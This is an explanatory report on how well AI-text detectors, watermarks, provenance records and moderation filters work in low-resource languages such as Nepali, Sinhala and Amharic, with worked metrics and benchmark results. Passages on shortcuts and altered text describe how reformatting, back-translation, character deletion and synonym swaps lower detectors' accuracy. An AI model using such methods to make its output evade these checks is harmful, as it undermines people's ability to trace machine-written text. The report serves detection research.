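# Whether AI-text detectors, watermarks and moderation tools work in low-resource languages

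## Low-resource languages and the tools that check AI text

A low-resource language has little digital text, labelled data or software. Most of the world's languages are low-resource, and AI systems now write in many of them. People can check this text with four kinds of tool: AI-text detectors, watermarks, provenance records, and classifiers that filter forbidden content. Developers have built and tested most of these tools on English. A tool that works in English may work poorly in Nepali, and often its accuracy in Nepali is unknown because nobody has tested it.

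Erdocia and Walsh (2026) write in *Understanding and Countering Dis/Misinformation from a Multilingual and Minority Language Perspective* that roughly 90% of the more than 7,000 living languages are low-resource. They report that only around one hundred languages are meaningfully represented in the data developers use to train AI systems.

### What counts as low-resource

Researchers don't agree on which languages count as low-resource. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 papers in the main archive of research on language technology. They found "low-resource" or a similar term applied to 1,073 languages, with from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers closely and found the term used for several different problems: a language's weak political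 and economic position, a lack of researchers or internet access, a lack of data and software, and speakers' lack of say in what gets built. Amharic has millions of speakers but is called low-resource because annotated datasets, computing power and specialists are all scarce.

Researchers usually judge how well resourced a language is by the classification in Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020). *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* sorts 2,485 languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, which stands in for unlabelled text. In a labelled dataset, people have attached the right answer to each text, such as "hateful" or "harmless".

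| Class | Name | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Almost none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Warlpiri, Dahalo |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some plain text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Nepali, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Amharic, Hausa, Zulu |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Hebrew, Urdu, Ukrainian |
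| 4 | Underdogs | Much plain text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Vietnamese, Hindi |
| 5 | Winners | Dominant online presence, heavy investment | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

Nepali, written in Devanagari, is in class 1, and Amharic, written in the Ethiopic script, is in class 2. Sinhala, which has its own script, is in two classes. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022) point out in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* that the 2020 list treated "Sinhala" and "Sinhalese" as separate languages and divided the datasets between them, with one name in class 0 and the other in class 1. None of the three languages is small by number of speakers. Amharic has 22 million by Joshi and colleagues' count, and Nepali and Sinhala each have more than 15 million.

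A language's class also depends on where one looks for data. When Ranathunga and de Silva added the datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, 87 languages changed class. Azerbaijani went from class 1 to class 4. Massoud and Ahmadi checked the classes against their own index, which scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on text collections, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and translated text. In 96.2% of comparisons between languages of different classes, the language in the higher class had the higher score. But scores within class 0 ranged from 0 to 60, so the bottom label covers languages with very different levels of resources. Naming affected these scores too. Malay, with some 250 million speakers on a broad count, scored only 24, largely because researchers file the data under Indonesian.

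Researchers define "low-resource" differently. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) puts most low-resource languages in classes 0 to 3, a range whose upper end includes Hebrew and Urdu. Another convention, which Massoud and Ahmadi report, counts every language beyond the hundred or so that mainstream web crawls and translation services support. Sinhala would probably not qualify under that convention, because Google Translate offers it. *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?* (Mohamed and Gubri, 2025) uses the term broadly, applying it to Vietnamese, Persian and Hebrew as well as Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil. Vietnamese is in class 4 of the older class-based scheme, one class below English. A finding about "low-resource" Vietnamese is therefore weak evidence about Sinhala, and each study's cut-off matters as much as its main finding.

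A model's coverage of a language doesn't replace testing the model in that language either. Massoud and Ahmadi list 1,849 languages for Apertus, an open language model from 2025, but they found only 210 languages in any of the nine multilingual benchmarks (standard tests) they examined. If a developer says that a model handles a language outside those 210, nobody can use these benchmarks to confirm it.

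### Four tools, four questions

Suppose a post in Nepali warns that a bank is about to fail. A reader would need a different tool to answer each of these questions: did a machine write the post, did a particular company's model write it, what happened to the file before it arrived, and does the post break the platform's rules?

An *AI-text detector* is software that estimates from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. A zero-shot detector scores how predictable the text is to a language model, without training on labelled examples. A trained detector is a classifier fitted to texts labelled as human or machine-written. Neither needs cooperation from the company whose model may have produced the text.

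A *watermark* does need that cooperation, because it is a statistical pattern that software places in a text during generation. A detector later uses a key to find the pattern. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common design, in which the key picks out part of the model's vocabulary and the software nudges the model towards that part at each step. The detector then tests whether the favoured items appear more often than expected by chance. A match points to a model that used this key, but if there is no match, the test can't show whether a person or another model wrote the text.

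A *provenance record* is signed data attached to a file, stating where the file came from and how it was changed. The signature lets a reader see whether anyone has altered the record since it was signed. Checking the record of a Nepali text doesn't require analysing the Nepali, but the record can be lost when someone copies the text into a new message.

*Moderation classifiers* sort what people post into allowed and disallowed content. *Safety filters* do the same for people's requests to an AI system, or for its answers. Neither tool is meant to determine whether a person or an AI wrote the text. The post with the bank rumour may break the rules even if a person wrote it and the file has a valid provenance record. Erdocia and Walsh write that moderation tuned on dominant languages can leave harmful posts up and remove legitimate posts in a minority language.

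### Tokens and why some languages need more of them

A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, using a vocabulary that its makers derive from a large body of text. Somide (2026) explains in *The African Language Tax* that sequences that are frequent in that text become single tokens, while rare ones stay in short pieces. If the vocabulary barely covers a script, these pieces can be as small as individual bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters.

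A short sentence shows the effect. "Nepali is my language" has four words, and so has its Nepali equivalent, नेपाली मेरो भाषा हो (*nepālī mero bhāṣā ho*). The tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, begins by cutting text with a fixed rule, and afterwards it can merge pieces only within those cuts. The rule treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. Devanagari, however, writes most vowels as signs attached to a consonant, and Unicode, the standard for encoding text, classes those signs as marks and not as letters. Every vowel sign therefore breaks the run:

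n | e | p | ā | l | ī   m | e | r | o   bh | ā | ṣ | ā   h | o

The rule splits the four words into 16 pieces, but it splits the English sentence into only four. The final count can't be lower than 16 because no later step can rejoin the pieces, and it may be higher because some pieces may split further into bytes.

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, found this fault while building a tokenizer for English and Nepali. They first blamed a shortage of Nepali text, but the token count did not change when they added more. In a controlled experiment, they raised the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95%, and the number of tokens per word changed by 1.7% under the old rule and by 33.9% under a rule that accepts vowel marks. With everything else equal, the amended rule cut Nepali from 4.78 tokens per word to 1.58. They found the same fault in 63.3% of the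 most-downloaded text-generation models that they could classify.

*Tokens per word*, the average number of pieces a tokenizer cuts a word into, is the standard measure for comparing languages. The table combines Regmi and colleagues' figures for Nepali with Somide's for Amharic. Both used collections of the same sentences translated into each language, so the content does not differ between languages.

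| Tokenizer | English | Nepali | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| o200k (GPT-4o, GPT-5) | 1.23 | 2.32 | 8.97 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 3.76 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.26 | 6.57 | – |
| GPT-2 | 1.28 | 10.97 | – |
| Llama 4 | about 1.2 | – | 3.74 |
| Gemma 4 | about 1.2 | – | 3.04 |

The number of tokens per word hardly varies between tokenizers for English, but it varies by a factor of three or more for Nepali and Amharic, so much of the excess in those languages comes from the tokenizer rather than the language. The Amharic numbers are somewhat uncertain because the standard method of counting words fits the Ethiopic script badly. Script matters even within one language. People often type Nepali in Latin letters, and *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) gives 3.00 tokens per word for such text with the Qwen2.5 tokenizer. This is less than half the Devanagari figure, though the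 two were measured on different sentences.

These counts matter for the checking tools because zero-shot detectors score text token by token, and common watermarking methods mark it the same way.

### How to measure whether a tool works

Most of these tools produce a score, and someone has to decide which scores count as suspicious. The *threshold* is the score above which the tool flags a text. Here are invented scores from a detector on ten Nepali essays, five by students and five by a language model:

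- Students: 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.74
- Model: 0.70, 0.81, 0.86, 0.90, 0.95

The detector ranks these essays well. The usual measure of ranking is *AUC*, the chance that a random positive text (here, a machine-written one) scores above a random negative one. Five machine-written essays and five student essays make 25 pairs. The machine-written essay scores higher in all but one pair, where it scores 0.70 and the student essay scores 0.74, so the AUC is 24/25, or 0.96. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

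Suppose the developer set the threshold at 0.50 because human essays in English rarely score higher. Three of the five students score above it, so the *false-positive rate*, the share of human texts that the tool wrongly flags, is 60%. The *detection rate*, the share of machine-written texts that it flags, is 100%. A school using this detector would accuse most of the honest students, even though the AUC is high. Raising the threshold to 0.75 clears all five students but misses one machine-written essay.

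| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 60% (3 of 5) | 0% (0 of 5) |
| Detection rate | 100% (5 of 5) | 80% (4 of 5) |
| Macro-F1 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 |

*Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 combines precision (the share of texts the tool put in a class that belong there) and recall (the share of texts belonging to a class that the tool found), using the formula F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). At the 0.50 threshold, the tool labels eight essays "machine", five of them correctly, so precision is 0.625, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.77. It labels two essays "human", both correctly, but misses the other three human essays, so precision is 1, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.57. Macro-F1 is therefore 0.67. Because each class has equal weight, a tool cannot get a high macro-F1 by doing well only on the more common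 class. Unlike AUC, macro-F1 changes with the threshold.

*Calibration* means using texts of known origin to set the detector's threshold so that it produces a chosen false-positive rate. Many studies, including Mohamed and Gubri's, choose 1% and report the detection rate at that threshold. The chosen rate holds only for text similar to the calibration texts, so a threshold set on English news may give a different rate on Nepali homework. Researchers have seen this kind of mismatch lead to false accusations in Kazakh.

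A badly chosen threshold can also make a tool that works appear to fail. For one combination of watermark and model, Nemecek and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.986 across eleven languages but a detection rate of zero, because the single threshold for all the languages was too high. Separate thresholds for each language raised the average detection rate to 79.9%. Setting those thresholds requires data, however. With five student essays, the smallest measurable false-positive rate above zero is 20%, and Nemecek and colleagues did not calibrate to a 1% rate with fewer than 200 unwatermarked texts. In a low-resource language, a few hundred suitable essays known to be written by people may be harder to get than the detector.

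## How AI-text detectors depend on the language of the text

A zero-shot AI-text detector works only in languages that its language model predicts well. A trained detector needs labelled texts, which are scarce or missing in most low-resource languages.

### Perplexity

Before each new token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), the probabilities after "President" include 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald".

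A model can also score a text that it did not write. Software runs the model over the text and records the probability of each token that actually comes next. The model used for this is the *scoring model*. It is usually a freely available model, because the people running a detector rarely have access to the model they suspect. The logarithms of the recorded probabilities add up to the text's log-likelihood:

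log p(x) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the text, xᵢ is its i-th token, and p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of that token given everything before it. Long texts have lower log-likelihoods simply because they contain more tokens, so detectors divide by the number of tokens, L. With the sign reversed, this average is the *log-perplexity*:

log PPL(x) = −(1/L) × log p(x)

*Perplexity* is the exponential of that number. A perplexity of 3 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

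Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity because models favour probable tokens, while people choose words for what they want to say. But perplexity also depends on the subject. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot asked to write about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer has high perplexity, like human writing, because the detector is given only the answer and not the request that explains its odd subject. "4, 5, 6" after "1, 2, 3" has low perplexity whoever writes it.

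### Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars

Two widely used detectors correct for the subject by comparing the text with what a model would have been likely to write at the same positions. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, define this score:

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

μ is the log-likelihood to expect if a model had picked the token at every position, and σ is the standard deviation of that log-likelihood. Both come from sums over the positions:

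μ = Σᵢ μᵢ, where μᵢ = Σᵥ q(v) log p(v)

σ² = Σᵢ [Σᵥ q(v) (log p(v))² − μᵢ²]

At each position, v runs through the whole vocabulary. p(v) is the probability of token v under the scoring model, and q(v) is its probability under a second model that supplies the alternatives. If the same model is used for both, −μ is its total uncertainty about the text, and the score shows whether the chosen tokens were more probable than expected given that uncertainty. In Bao and colleagues' tests, machine-written texts typically scored around 3 and human texts around 0.

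Binoculars, the detector from Hans and colleagues, uses a ratio instead. It needs two similar models with the same tokenizer:

B(x) = log PPL₁(x) / log X-PPL₁,₂(x)

log X-PPL₁,₂(x) = −(1/L) × Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v) log p₂(v)

Binoculars divides the text's log-perplexity under model 1 by the log of the *cross-perplexity*, which measures how improbable model 1's predictions are according to model 2. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so its effect on the ratio largely cancels out. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. The capybara text scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged it as machine-written.

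### What happens when the scoring model doesn't know the language

In an invented example, a machine and a person each write a Sinhala text of four tokens. A competent scoring model narrows each position to three options, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The machine's tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. The person's tokens are less predictable, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

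In natural logarithms, the machine's text has a log-likelihood of 3 × log 0.6 + log 0.3 = −2.74, which gives a log-perplexity of 2.74/4 = 0.68. The expected log-likelihood is 4 × (0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = −3.59, with a standard deviation of 1.12. The Fast-DetectGPT score is therefore (−2.74 + 3.59)/1.12 = 0.76. If the second model gives the same three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the log cross-perplexity is 0.94 and the Binoculars ratio is 0.73.

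Now suppose a scoring model was trained on very little Sinhala. It can't narrow the next token to fewer than a hundred options, and gives 50 of them a probability of 0.012 each and the other 50 a probability of 0.008 each. These slight preferences are unrelated to what a fluent writer would choose, so suppose also that each text contains two tokens from each group. The second model for Binoculars is just as poor and gives each of the hundred tokens a probability of 0.01.

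| | Competent scorer, machine text | Competent scorer, human text | Poor scorer, machine text | Poor scorer, human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.98 | 3.10 | 102 | 102 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.76 | −0.83 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Binoculars | 0.73 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three measures separate the texts with the competent scorer but give both the same score with the poor one. Any difference the poor scorer produced between another pair of texts would be due to chance. Changing the threshold can't separate texts with equal scores.

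The example also suggests that a detector with a poor scorer will tend to mistake machine text for human text. With the poor scorer, both texts have a Binoculars score above 0.901, so the detector would pass both as human. Hans and colleagues found this pattern in languages with little web text, including Urdu, where Binoculars rarely flagged human text but often classified machine text as human. They suspected that the scoring models, two versions of Falcon-7B, were weak in those languages, and expected a better multilingual pair to catch more. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026), a later study of Kazakh, supports their view. It found that the choice of scoring model mattered more than the choice of formula. However, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that no single model covers all languages and subjects.

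Tokenization makes the problem worse. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that zero-shot detectors lose power on texts with few tokens, where the scores of human writing also vary more. In *SPADE* (2026), Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.787 on texts cut to 75 tokens, compared with 0.982 for a trained method. With the Llama 3 tokenizer, 75 tokens make about 60 words of English, 20 of Nepali and 6 of Amharic.

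Some of the extra tokens also carry almost no information about the writer. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, every Sinhala letter takes three bytes, and the first byte is always the same. If a tokenizer splits Sinhala into bytes, even a weak model can learn to predict that first byte. These predictable tokens lower the perplexity of both human and machine texts. A detector that uses a raw perplexity threshold set on English could then wrongly flag human texts as machine-written, instead of missing machine-written ones.

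### Trained detectors and multilingual encoders

Trained detectors are currently more accurate than zero-shot ones in languages with enough labelled data. *DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) compared twelve detectors in eight major languages, including English, Arabic and Chinese. The best trained detector averaged a macro-F1 of 0.96 across eight kinds of test, while the zero-shot detectors Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.68 and 0.48.

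That detector, like many others, started from a multilingual *encoder*, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers instead of continuing it. Developers build such a detector in two stages, the first of which is pretraining on unlabelled text. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained the encoder XLM-R to fill in hidden tokens in web text in 100 languages. He, Gao and Chen (2021), in *DeBERTaV3*, trained mDeBERTa, another common choice, on the same text collection, CC-100, with a third as many training passes. In their task, a helper model replaces some tokens with plausible alternatives, and the main model learns to spot the replacements.

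In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers add a final layer that turns the encoder's numbers into a score between 0 and 1. They then adjust the model until labelled machine texts score near 1 and labelled human texts near 0. This takes little computing power (one of Ozaman's training runs took about ten minutes), so the labelled texts are usually harder to obtain.

CC-100 does include Nepali, Sinhala and Amharic, though in small amounts:

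| Language | Tokens in CC-100 (millions) | Size (GiB) | English tokens for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55,608 | 300.8 | 1 |
| Urdu | 730 | 5.7 | 76 |
| Kazakh | 476 | 6.4 | 117 |
| Sinhala | 243 | 3.6 | 229 |
| Nepali | 237 | 3.8 | 235 |
| Amharic | 68 | 0.8 | 818 |
| Hausa | 56 | 0.3 | 993 |

Conneau and colleagues found that a model of this type usually needs at least a few hundred MiB of text in a language. Nepali and Sinhala are well above that minimum, Amharic is somewhat above it, and Hausa is close to it. XLM-R's training procedure partly makes up for the imbalance by sampling languages with little data more often than their share of the text. The procedure counts sentences, but if token counts are used as an approximation, the model saw English about 5 times as often as Nepali, rather than the 235 times that their shares would give.

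CC-100 has separate collections of Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu in Latin letters, but none of Nepali, which people often type that way. A model of fixed size also has less capacity for each language as more are added. In one of Conneau and colleagues' experiments, increasing the number of languages from 7 to 100 lowered average accuracy on a test of sentence understanding from 71.8% to 67.7%.

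### Transfer to a language without labelled texts

If there are no labelled Sinhala texts, developers can fine-tune the encoder on labelled English texts and apply the detector to Sinhala. This *cross-lingual transfer* can work because pretraining tends to give similar sentences in different languages similar numbers, so a rule learned in one language may also work in another.

In some tasks, a model trained in one language also works well in others. After fine-tuning on English alone, XLM-R averaged 80.9% accuracy across 15 languages at judging whether one sentence follows from another. That task depends on meaning, which a sentence and its translation share. Signs of machine authorship, such as stock phrases or sentences of very even length, may differ between English and Sinhala, so this result is only weak evidence that an English-trained detector works in Sinhala. Wu and colleagues found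 that trained detectors lost more accuracy than zero-shot ones on languages absent from their labelled data. In *CEAID*, Macko and Kopal (2025) found that training on several languages generally worked better than training on one.

An English detector may wrongly flag human-written Sinhala text that has been machine-translated into English. Macko and Kopal describe an earlier test of this approach with human texts in seven languages, including Czech, Latvian and Spanish. Detectors wrongly flagged the translated texts more often than texts that people had written directly in English. Machine translation is itself machine-written, so it can add the patterns that a detector looks for.

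### Shortcuts

Fine-tuning trains a detector to use any feature that separates the texts labelled human-written from those labelled AI-written, even if it is unrelated to authorship. A *shortcut* is a feature that separates them only because of how the dataset was assembled.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, show how well a detector can perform by relying on shortcuts. They took ten sets of English scientific texts and trained a simple classifier on 27 features, such as sentence length, punctuation and line breaks, without giving it the words themselves. Its macro-F1 ranged from 0.833 to 0.997. In one set, checking for a double space classified 99% of the texts correctly. The human abstracts had kept the spacing and line breaks of their source files, while the machine-written ones had come straight from a model as clean blocks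 of text.

They then tested whether existing detectors rely on such cues by changing the line breaks and other formatting of machine-written abstracts to match the human ones, without changing a word. For one public detector, this reversed 42–58% of the correct decisions, after subtracting the effect of a comparable edit that kept the machine style. That range may be inflated, because it covers only texts that the detector had originally caught. Across all the machine-written abstracts, the detector's score fell by 0.20 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores of another detector, RADAR, barely changed, so not every detector relies on these cues. XLM-R can't use extra spaces or line breaks, because its type of tokenizer discards them.

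It can still use other shortcuts. Ozaman looked for them in a Kazakh collection of pre-ChatGPT human passages and texts from several language models:

| Possible shortcut | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Median 175 words; 0.5% under 120 words | Median 153 words; 18.5% under 120 words |
| Digits | 86% contain a digit | 28% contain a digit |
| Punctuation | 2.2% contain the single-character ellipsis | 0.3% contain it |
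| Stray characters | Almost none contain a non-breaking hyphen | 41.7% of texts from one model, gpt-oss-120b, contain one |
| Genre and form | Extracts from published pages | Complete compositions written to order |

Ozaman standardised the punctuation and removed stray characters before training, but human and machine texts still differed in length, digits and form. These differences can lead a detector to wrongly flag honest writers. A fine-tuned mDeBERTa wrongly flagged 2.4% of human passages without digits, compared with 0.6% of those with digits. It also flagged short human texts more often than longer ones, which Ozaman attributes partly to the short machine texts in the training data.

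*Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that human texts in another widely used detection dataset often had spaces before commas, probably left over from processing, while nearly every text from GPT-4o had double line breaks.

### Why a near-perfect score can mislead

Developers usually test a detector on part of the dataset that they kept out of training. This shows whether the detector has merely memorised its training texts, but not whether it relies on a shortcut, because the same shortcut is present in both parts. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes this point about classifiers for fake news and sarcasm, where text length served as a shortcut in several languages, including Urdu. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI-text detectors, which can learn the features of the machine texts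 in their training data without learning the features of machine writing in general.

Ozaman's results show that a high score is hard to interpret. The fine-tuned mDeBERTa had an AUC of 0.998, but a simple classifier using 23 surface statistics, such as punctuation rates and the spread of sentence lengths, reached 0.979. Length can't fully explain these scores, because both held up when Ozaman compared only passages of 120 to 220 words. Some of the remaining differences may be real features of machine writing, such as the smaller variation in sentence length in the machine-written Kazakh. But the human texts were also extracts, while the machine texts were complete compositions, so Ozaman treats the score as an upper bound for real submissions.

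Developers can check for shortcuts by training a classifier on surface features alone, matching the lengths of human and machine texts, or changing the formatting to see whether the detector's verdicts change. They can also remove known shortcuts before training. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy standardised the formatting of affected datasets, the macro-F1 of detectors trained on them rose from 0.33 to 0.65 on unaffected datasets. The most direct check is to test the detector on a second dataset from different sources, but many low-resource languages don't have even one detection dataset.

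## What detector tests in Asian and African languages have found

Trained detectors can tell human from machine text in many Asian and African languages when the test texts resemble the training texts. Some do much worse on new kinds of text or on altered text. For Nepali, Sinhala and Amharic, the benchmark with the most languages gives scores too erratic to show how well a detector would work.

### The texts in BLUFF

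*BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors in 78 languages. The benchmark's two tasks are to decide whether a news text is true or false and whether a person or a machine wrote it. Each task also has a version with more classes.

The human texts come from 130 fact-checking organisations and cover 57 languages unevenly. German has 13,830 samples, while 28 languages have fewer than 100 each, including Sinhala with 67. Nepali and Amharic have none, so the human texts in those tests came from elsewhere, probably from the news articles that Lucas and colleagues used to generate the machine texts. One of their four news collections covers 78 languages.

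The researchers gave these articles to 19 language models to produce the machine texts. A single long prompt gave the model a series of roles. For false news, the model analysed the article, added falsehoods using two of 36 manipulation tactics, checked and corrected its changes, translated the result and turned it into a social media post. For true news, it reworded the article but kept the facts. Some prompts were for translating from English into 70 other languages, and others were for translating from 50 languages into English.

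An automatic filter then removed defective texts, bad translations and texts without the requested changes, leaving 78,443 of 181,966 samples. In Amharic, only 73 true-news samples remained, so Lucas and colleagues added 300 more. The filter also made the mix of models very uneven, keeping 86–87% of the texts from GPT-4.1 but rejecting 99.8% of those from Llama 4 Scout. It isn't clear which 19 models the team used, because the *BLUFF* project page (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026) has two conflicting lists, one with GPT-4.1 and o1 and the other with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

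BLUFF counts a language as high-resource if it is among the top 20 by share of web content. The other 58 languages are "low-resource", including Swedish, Danish and Hungarian as well as Amharic and Fula.

### The 25.3-point gap

Lucas and colleagues report that detectors lose up to 25.3 points of macro-F1 (on a scale from 0 to 100, used in the rest of this section) in low-resource languages. They found this drop on the finer version of the true-or-false task, which sorts news into eight classes by whether it is true or false and which of four kinds of authorship it has. It was the largest drop among nine encoders. XLM-100, an older model, fell from 53.5 in high-resource languages to 28.2 in low-resource ones. XLM-R-large, the most accurate encoder on that task, fell by 10.7 points, from 66.4 to 55.7.

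The gap is much smaller when the detector only has to separate human from machine text. The table gives average scores for five of the nine encoders. "Transfer" means the detector had no labelled texts in the low-resource languages, and "joint" means it learned from labelled texts in all the languages together.

| Encoder | Transfer, high-resource | Transfer, low-resource | Joint, high-resource | Joint, low-resource |
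|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 87.2 | 83.0 | 84.1 | 89.5 |
| mBERT | 87.3 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 91.2 |
| LaBSE | 82.4 | 78.5 | 88.7 | 93.2 |
| XLM-R | 78.9 | 79.7 | 82.4 | 87.6 |
| XLM-R-large | 49.3 | 44.4 | 77.0 | 81.2 |

With transfer, mDeBERTa lost only 4.2 points in low-resource languages. XLM-R-large with transfer scored about as badly as guessing, even in high-resource languages, so its training probably failed. After joint training on about 600 labelled texts per language, a realistic number to collect for many languages, all nine encoders did better in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

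It isn't clear why joint training reversed the gap. Language models may write worse Nepali than French, which would make the Nepali easier to detect as machine-written. The human and machine texts in low-resource languages may also differ more in origin, which would give detectors more cues unrelated to whether a machine wrote the text.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of the training data for the transfer tests. According to notes under the detailed results, the detectors were trained only on English. But elsewhere the paper names the 20 high-resource languages as the training languages, and its list of data splits has 15,968 training texts, which matches about 800 per language. The second account is more likely, and if it is right, the results don't show how well a detector trained on English alone would work in Sinhala.

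The texts used to test whether detectors could tell human from machine writing also came from the same collection as the training texts. For the true-or-false task, Lucas and colleagues tried their detectors on outside datasets, and the scores fell sharply. The jointly trained mDeBERTa scored 98.3 in high-resource languages and 90.4 in low-resource ones on BLUFF's own texts, but 67.3 on the outside data. LaBSE fell from above 96 in both groups to 47.5. Recognising false news is a different problem from recognising machine text, but these falls give reason to doubt that BLUFF's authorship scores would hold on other texts.

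Asking a language model who wrote a text worked badly. Lucas and colleagues tested seven small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, using instructions in English and in the language of the text. Average scores ranged from 46.2 to 64.5, while guessing would score about 50.

### Scores for Nepali, Sinhala and Amharic

The table shows BLUFF's scores by language for the human-or-machine task, with English for comparison. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest score among the nine encoders.

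| Language | mDeBERTa, transfer | mDeBERTa, joint | All encoders, transfer | All encoders, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 72.6 | 97.8 | 50.0–78.1 | 83.3–100.0 |
| Sinhala | 69.6 | 81.2 | 36.4–100.0 | 62.8–100.0 |
| Amharic | 67.8 | 96.9 | 56.3–94.3 | 63.3–100.0 |
| Hausa | 76.3 | 100.0 | 45.0–100.0 | 57.8–100.0 |
| Urdu | 92.6 | 100.0 | 49.3–92.6 | 76.4–100.0 |
| English | 65.8 | 77.9 | 32.7–100.0 | 57.5–100.0 |

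The mDeBERTa columns suggest that a detector scores around 70 without labelled texts in Nepali, Sinhala or Amharic, and that a few hundred labelled texts raise the score to between 81 and 98.

Other results in the table give reason to doubt this explanation. With transfer, mDeBERTa did worse in English than in any of the other five languages, even though English was among its training languages. After joint training, XLM-17, an encoder pretrained on only 17 languages, scored 100.0 in Sinhala and 63.5 in English. Chance can't easily explain differences this large. The joint-training tests had about 250 texts per language, and with two classes of similar size, chance would usually move a score near 80 by no more than about 5 points up or down.

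In the transfer tests, XLM-17 also scored exactly 50.0 in 26 of the 51 low-resource languages with results. A guessing detector's scores would vary around 50 rather than equal it so often, so these figures may contain a calculation or compilation error.

The same doubt applies to the averages, because averaging evens out random errors but doesn't remove a systematic one. mDeBERTa's 87.2 in high-resource languages, for example, is the mean of its scores in 20 languages. Averaging also hides large differences within the low-resource group. With transfer, mDeBERTa averaged 96.7 in Danish, Swedish, Norwegian and Finnish but 75.9 in Amharic, Fula, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Somali and Swahili. But LaBSE averaged 78.5 and 76.1 in the same two groups, so BLUFF doesn't settle whether detectors work worse in African languages than in Nordic ones.

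### Hindi, Telugu and Tamil

*IndicDetect* (Devalla, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covered only three languages but tested more directly what happens when the text changes. For each language, the study paired 4,000 human texts (academic writing, news, creative writing and film reviews) with 12,000 texts from GPT-4.1, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-v3.2. Every text in the tests had at least 400 tokens, so a detector couldn't treat very short length as a sign of human writing.

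With fixed prompts, nearly all the machine-written academic texts in Telugu began with almost the same sentence, which a detector could have used as a shortcut. To avoid this, Devalla and colleagues took four keywords from each human text and asked the model to write a text based on them. The human creative texts are largely poems and song lyrics, while the machine-written ones are probably prose, because the prompts asked for open-ended narratives. A detector may therefore partly be separating verse from prose.

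Devalla and colleagues tested each detector under four main conditions. In the easiest, the training and test texts were of the same kinds. In the new-domain test, a detector was trained on one domain, such as news, and tested on the other three. In the new-generator test, it was trained on one language model's texts and tested on the others'. The last test used machine texts altered in seven ways, including translating them into Chinese and back, deleting characters, adding spaces and swapping synonyms. The table shows macro-F1 for two trained detectors, XLM-R-large and Qwen 2.5-7B, and for the zero-shot detector Binoculars.

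| Detector | Language | Same kinds of text | New domain | New generator | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large | Telugu | 97.7 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 96.2 |
| XLM-R-large | Hindi | 96.0 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 61.3 |
| XLM-R-large | Tamil | 94.2 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Telugu | 98.4 | 55.2 | 86.6 | 96.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Hindi | 99.2 | 57.9 | 77.8 | 60.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Tamil | 96.3 | 57.8 | 81.2 | 89.3 |
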